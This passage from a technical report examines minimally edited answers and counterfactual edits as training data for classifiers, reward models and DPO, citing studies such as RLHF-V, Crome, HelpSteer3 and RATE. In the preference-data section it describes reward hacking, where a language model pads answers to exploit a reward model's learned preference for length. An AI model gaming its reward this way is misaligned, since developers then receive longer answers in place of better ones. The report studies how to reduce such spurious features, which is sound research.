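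But the researchers had created the spurious correlation themselves, so they knew exactly what to change. Keeping the original label after an edit can also be a mistake. If a critic gave a low rating because the food was bad, a version of the review that doesn't mention the food may no longer justify that rating. Matching on the food rating and the overall rating reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

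Imperfect edits can still be useful. In a simulation, edits moved the spurious feature only part of the way to its new value. When the spurious correlation was strong, these edits outperformed reweighting even when they moved the feature only about a fifth of the distance on average.

### What cheap generation leaves for people

The cost ratio approaches zero as the price of an edit does, and Khashabi and colleagues found that free edits kept improving accuracy. But someone still has to check the labels. If a check costs k and a share s of the edits is correct, each usable edit costs k/s. The next table applies this formula to the failure rates in *People Make Better Edits*, using the $0.15 that Kaushik and colleagues paid per verification in their first study.

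| Editor | Checking cost per usable edit, sexism | Checking cost per usable edit, hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $0.17 | $0.26 |
| Polyjuice and Flan-T5 together | about $0.70 | about $0.94 |

A human edit costs $0.65 and one check costs $0.15, for a total of $0.80. An unreliable model can cost as much per usable edit, even if its text is free, because its failed edits must be checked too. These prices come from other tasks, and a failed edit can still be used in the data under its correct label. ChatGPT's edits would still be much cheaper than human ones, and a better model would bring the cost closer to the price of a single check.

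A language model can also write new examples, or label existing ones, as easily as it can edit. In the same study, ChatGPT, given only a few examples, often classified abusive messages better than the RoBERTa models trained on edits. The researchers suspect that it had already seen some of the test data, because it did poorly on a sexism dataset published after its release. But where a large model can already do the task reliably, its edits are mainly useful for training a smaller and cheaper classifier, and they need to be compared with simply using the large model's labels.

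Adding more edits eventually stops improving accuracy in new domains. When Howard and colleagues increased their generated edits from 4,732 to 7,489, accuracy on the contrast sets kept rising, but accuracy on Amazon levelled off.

People still have to decide what the label means. When two researchers judged edited messages for sexism, their agreement before discussion was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Generating more examples can't settle such borderline cases, and a model used to check the labels would settle them based on whatever was in its training data.

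The variety of generated edits also needs checking. Howard and colleagues' generated sentences were more predictable to a language model than human edits and had a smaller share of distinct word pairs. Asking for different types of edit doesn't guarantee getting them. In the study of abusive messages, Polyjuice returned nothing for one of its eight types and responded unevenly to the others, most often with simple word replacements.

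ChatGPT deleted the names of groups from hateful messages more often than human editors did. Training on such edits can lead a classifier to flag harmless messages as hateful. Researchers can instead prompt ChatGPT to keep the group's name and change what the message says about the group.

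## Minimally edited answers as preference data

Developers usually train language models on comparisons as well as on labelled examples. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models pick up spurious features, as classifiers do. If longer answers tend to win the comparisons, a reward model can learn to favour length, and the language model can then raise its score by padding its answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

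CAD suggests another way to make preference pairs. An editor corrects an answer with as few changes as possible, and the corrected version counts as the better answer. The original and its revision form a single training example, so shuffling the data can't separate them.

### How shared features cancel

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, and let y_w and y_l be the better and the worse answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that y_w wins as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training minimises

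L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the better answer leads by 2.

Now suppose that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = w·f, where f lists the features of the answer. Each training step adds a multiple of

(1 − p)(f_w − f_l)

to the weights, where p is the current probability that the better answer wins. A feature with the same value in both answers has a difference of zero, so the pair can't change its weight.

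*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example answer about a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The answer counts only two at one point, and the revision corrects this to three. We assume that the revision changed nothing else and describe each answer by its correctness (0 or 1), its length in hundreds of words and its warmth of tone (0 or 1). This report's table compares this pair with two independently written answers. The weights start at zero, so p is 0.5, and the step size is 1.

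| Pair | Worse answer | Better answer | Difference | Weights after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and correction | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| Independent answers | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

Next, both reward models score a short, plain, correct answer (1, 1, 0) and a long, warm, wrong one (0, 3, 1). The model trained on the correction scores them 0.5 and 0. The model trained on the independent pair scores them 1 and 2, so it ranks the wrong answer higher.

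Differences in length average out over many independent pairs if the longer answer loses as often as it wins. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) splits the difference between two answers into three parts: the behaviour people want, shallow features that accompany it, and random variation in wording. A good correction should remove both the shallow features, which bias the result, and the random variation, which only increases the amount of data that training needs.

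Even in theory, the cancellation only leaves a weight unchanged, whereas plain CAD pushes the weight of a word like "horror" towards zero. If ordinary comparisons have already given length a positive weight, edited pairs reduce it only indirectly, by letting correctness account for more of those comparisons. A neural network's reward also isn't linear, so length may raise the reward of a correct answer more than that of an incorrect one. Its effect then doesn't cancel, even when the two answers are equally long.

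Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model with the same loss. Its reward is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability before this training, and β is a constant. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, each predicted from the text before it. In an edited pair, all the tokens before the first edit therefore cancel exactly. Identical words after the edit cancel only approximately, because they follow different text.

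### Human corrections of image descriptions

Yu and colleagues applied the idea to models that answer questions about images. These models often hallucinate, meaning they describe things that aren't in the picture. Annotators took about 1,400 answers from a model called Muffin and corrected the wrong passages directly. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

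The researchers trained Muffin on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives corrected passages five times the weight of unchanged ones. Human judges then counted how many answers to 146 test questions contained a hallucination.

| Training | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% |
| Muffin with extra training on ordinary image questions | 65.1% |
| The same, then corrections with plain DPO | 57.5% |
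| The same, then corrections with weighted DPO | 55.5% |

The ordinary training data accounts for half of the total improvement. Weighted DPO beats plain DPO by only about three answers. The 34.8% reduction in the abstract is the relative drop in answers with hallucinated objects. For hallucinations of all kinds, the relative drop is about 26%.

To compare corrections with ordinary rankings, Yu and colleagues trained a model on 2,200 human rankings from another project instead of their own data. A model trained on only 200 corrections hallucinated about as often. Because the data came from different projects, more than the method of annotation may have differed. The comparison also doesn't account for annotation time, and correcting an answer probably takes longer than choosing between two.

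An annotator who corrects an answer also produces one that is right, whereas the better answer in a ranked pair may still contain hallucinations. The advantage of corrections could therefore come as much from better preferred answers as from the small difference within each pair.

### Revisions by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed an experiment that separates these two explanations. They started with 32,000 prompts and made four sets of pairs for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024:

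- Llama's answer and a minimal revision of it by GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model
- two answers by Llama, with GPT-4-turbo judging which was better
- two answers by other models, which a judge had already compared
- Llama's answer and an answer that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, with the latter always counted as better

GPT-4-turbo writes the better answer in both the first set and the last, but only the first contains revisions. The sets use the same prompts and are close in size, with between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs each after filtering. The revised pairs probably cost more than the judged ones, because GPT-4-turbo has to write a whole answer to revise one, while a judge only has to explain its choice and give a verdict.

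The researchers trained Llama on each set with five objectives and saved 18 checkpoints per run. The main test was the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the best checkpoint's gain in points and the Jaccard similarity of the two answers' tokens, the measure Kaushik and colleagues used to compare editors.

| Pairs | Similarity | June, DPO | June, best objective | August, DPO | August, best objective |
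|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| Two Llama answers, judged | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |
| Two answers by other models, judged | 18% | 1.10 | 2.70 | 4.30 | 4.80 |
| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's own | 24% | −5.00 | 2.45 | −3.10 | 5.05 |

Comparing the first and last rows gives the best evidence for minimal edits. With DPO, training on the revised pairs did 5.6 points better than training on the unrevised ones in June and 8.2 points better in August. Having a stronger author write the winning answers is not enough. For the unrevised pairs, the best objective was ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers, which ignores the losing ones.

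The evidence against ordinary comparisons is weaker. With DPO, the revised pairs did worse than judged pairs of Llama's own answers in both versions. They came out ahead only with APO-zero, a loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced in the same paper:

L = −σ(r(x, y_w)) + σ(r(x, y_l)).

DPO only makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, which it can do while making both less likely. APO-zero raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. Under APO-zero, the effects of features shared by both answers cancel at the start of training, when both rewards are zero, but later they cancel only if the two rewards are equal in size. APO-zero gave the best result, even though the cancellation argument applies less exactly to it than to DPO.

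The lead over the best judged set was 3 points in June but only 0.6 in August. Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints on the test itself inflates all these gains. The June version of the test has 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Averaged over all checkpoints, the lead was 1.3 points in June and 0.9 in August. More than half of the June gain came from trivia questions, while accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

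On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers and the score is adjusted for length, training on judged pairs of Llama's own answers raised the score by up to 7.6 points, compared with up to 5.1 for the revised pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this test less because it has no known correct answers.

The revised pairs were also far from minimal. Changing one answer into the other took more than 1,100 single-character edits on average, compared with about 1,250 for the judged pairs. Two judged answers by Llama were nearly as similar (39%) as an answer and its revision (43%), probably because a model tends to phrase its answers in similar ways. The paper calls the revised set the most contrastive "by a wide margin", which seems too strong for these figures.

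### Changing one quality at a time

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), makes more specific edits. A language model lists the qualities that should decide which answer is better, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to change one of them, improving the answer if it is weak in that quality and making it worse if it is strong. The better of the original and the rewrite counts as the winner.

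Crome also adds neutral pairs, which have no winner. The simplest kind takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so any difference in length or tone should no longer matter. For these pairs, the intended loss is

L = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest when d is zero. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, which would encourage large differences instead, but the text makes the purpose clear.)

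Neutral pairs can reduce a weight that is already too high, which edited pairs can't. Suppose the reward model above, with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), is given two irrelevant answers that differ by (0, 1, 1). Their scores differ by 1, and one training step changes the weights to about (0.5, 0.27, 0.27). This example assumes that correctness disappears once the question changes. The answers may still differ in a general quality such as clarity, and training on the tie would then reduce its weight too.

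The experiments fit this account. Srivastava and colleagues found that training on edited pairs alone gave worse results than every version that added neutral pairs. This held on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and on reWordBench, which applies changes that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text.

The next table gives the RewardBench accuracy, in percent, of reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers taken from other prompts.

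| Base model | Original comparisons | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

Crome beat RRM by 2.0 to 5.5 points on average, and by 6 to 11 points on the safety questions. On the hardest chat questions, it did worse than RRM for two of the three base models. Crome adds its edited and neutral pairs to the original comparisons, so it trains on more data than the baseline in the first column. These results therefore don't show whether collecting more ordinary comparisons would have worked as well. Each edited pair also takes several calls to a language model.

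The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 4 answers to choose from, Crome's pick beat the ordinary reward model's in 28.1% of cases and lost in 13.9%. With 32, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. Srivastava and colleagues take the rising win rate as a sign that Crome resists rare spurious features, which are more likely to turn up among many answers. But excluding ties, Crome won 67% of the comparisons in both cases, so its win rate rose because there were fewer ties, not because its advantage grew.

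They also prove, for a simplified reward, that the error from training on edited pairs depends mainly on the number of causal features and only weakly on the number of spurious ones. The proof assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a causal feature leaves the spurious ones unchanged. Real corrections often violate the second assumption because fixing an answer can make it longer.

### When the edited answer always wins

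If the edited answer is preferred in every pair, any trace of the editor becomes a spurious feature, much as "not" did in the NLI edits. Suppose an editor has a favourite phrase that appears in every revision and in no original. The phrase and correctness then both differ by 1 between the two answers in every pair, so a linear reward model whose weights start at zero gives them equal weight. A wrong answer with the phrase would score the same as a correct answer without it.

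GPT-4-turbo's revisions leave such traces. In the restaurant example, it corrected the count but also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The researchers had asked it for clearer, more correct and more engaging answers, so the addition was partly intended. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observe that contrastive training will exploit any difference between the two answers. Before training, Llama gave its own answers a much higher probability than the revisions, which gave it a ready way to tell them apart.

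Length may be another trace of revision. After DPO on the revised pairs, Llama's answers were 966 characters longer on average, compared with 341 after DPO on judged pairs of its own answers. With APO-zero, the increases were almost the same (520 and 484), so the revisions can't fully explain the added length. The researchers had discarded revisions that changed an answer's length too much, and they suggest telling the reviser not to add length.

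Human editors also change the length of answers. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote feedback on language models' answers, and other annotators edited 14,461 of the answers to follow it. This number excludes answers that were already perfect or bad enough to need a complete rewrite. Editing made programming answers 782 characters longer on average (about a third), probably because editors added comments and handled unusual cases. It hardly changed the average length of answers to general and scientific questions. If the programming edits were used as preference pairs, a reward model could get many of them right by choosing the longer answer.

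One remedy is to include edited answers among both the preferred and the rejected answers. Crome does this by making some answers worse, although the inserted errors may leave traces of their own. HelpSteer3 uses human edits. Some early editors had ignored the feedback and made whatever changes they liked, so the researchers later had those answers edited again. For 3,274 answers, they paired the good edit once with the bad edit and once with the unedited answer. A reward model that simply preferred edited text would be right on every pair with an unedited answer but on only about half of the pairs with two edits, for an overall accuracy of about 75%.

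Bad edits still shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. The researchers suspect that careless editors found it easier to delete text than to write it.

Wang and colleagues used this reward model to improve a language model that edits answers. Before that training, the editor returned about 30% of answers unchanged, and afterwards it no longer did. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. The experiment tests the whole editing system, so it does not compare edited pairs with ordinary ones at equal number or equal cost.

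### Rewriting twice

Traces of editing also distort attempts to measure what a reward model has learned. Suppose a developer wants to know how much positive sentiment raises a reward model's scores. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative answers isn't enough, because the negative ones may also contain more typos. The developer could instead have a language model rewrite each answer with the opposite sentiment and compare the scores, but the rewrite may also fix the typos.

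Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. They rewrite a positive answer to be negative, then rewrite the result to be positive again, and compare the two rewrites with each other. The original drops out of the comparison. If Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) are rewrites of y with and without the attribute, the estimate for an answer that starts with it is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)),

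where R is the reward model's score. For an answer that starts without the attribute, the order of the rewrites is reversed.

For example, suppose a reward model gives 2 points for positive sentiment and 1 point for having no typos. Every original contains typos, and every rewrite removes them.

| Original | Its score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
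|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Negative | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The true effect is 2. Single rewrites give the right average only if half of the originals are positive. If 80% are positive, the single-rewrite average is 1.4, while the double-rewrite estimate is still 2.

Reber and colleagues show that the problem occurs with real data. When they used GPT-4o to rewrite answers from a public preference dataset twice, the sentiment returned to where it had started, but the distribution of scores from the reward model ArmoRM did not. They also observed that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, whichever way it was changing the text.

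Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is right on average under two main assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, which fails if the rewriting model writes more when making an answer positive. The second is that the effect of those changes on the score adds to the effect of everything else, which fails if the reward model penalises typos only in answers that are otherwise good. They present these conditions as sufficient, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate.

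A reviser could produce cleaner training pairs by rewriting the worse answer twice, once keeping its error and once correcting it, so that both versions have the reviser's style. This would roughly double the amount of rewriting, and some differences in style would remain if the reviser wrote differently when keeping an error than when fixing one.
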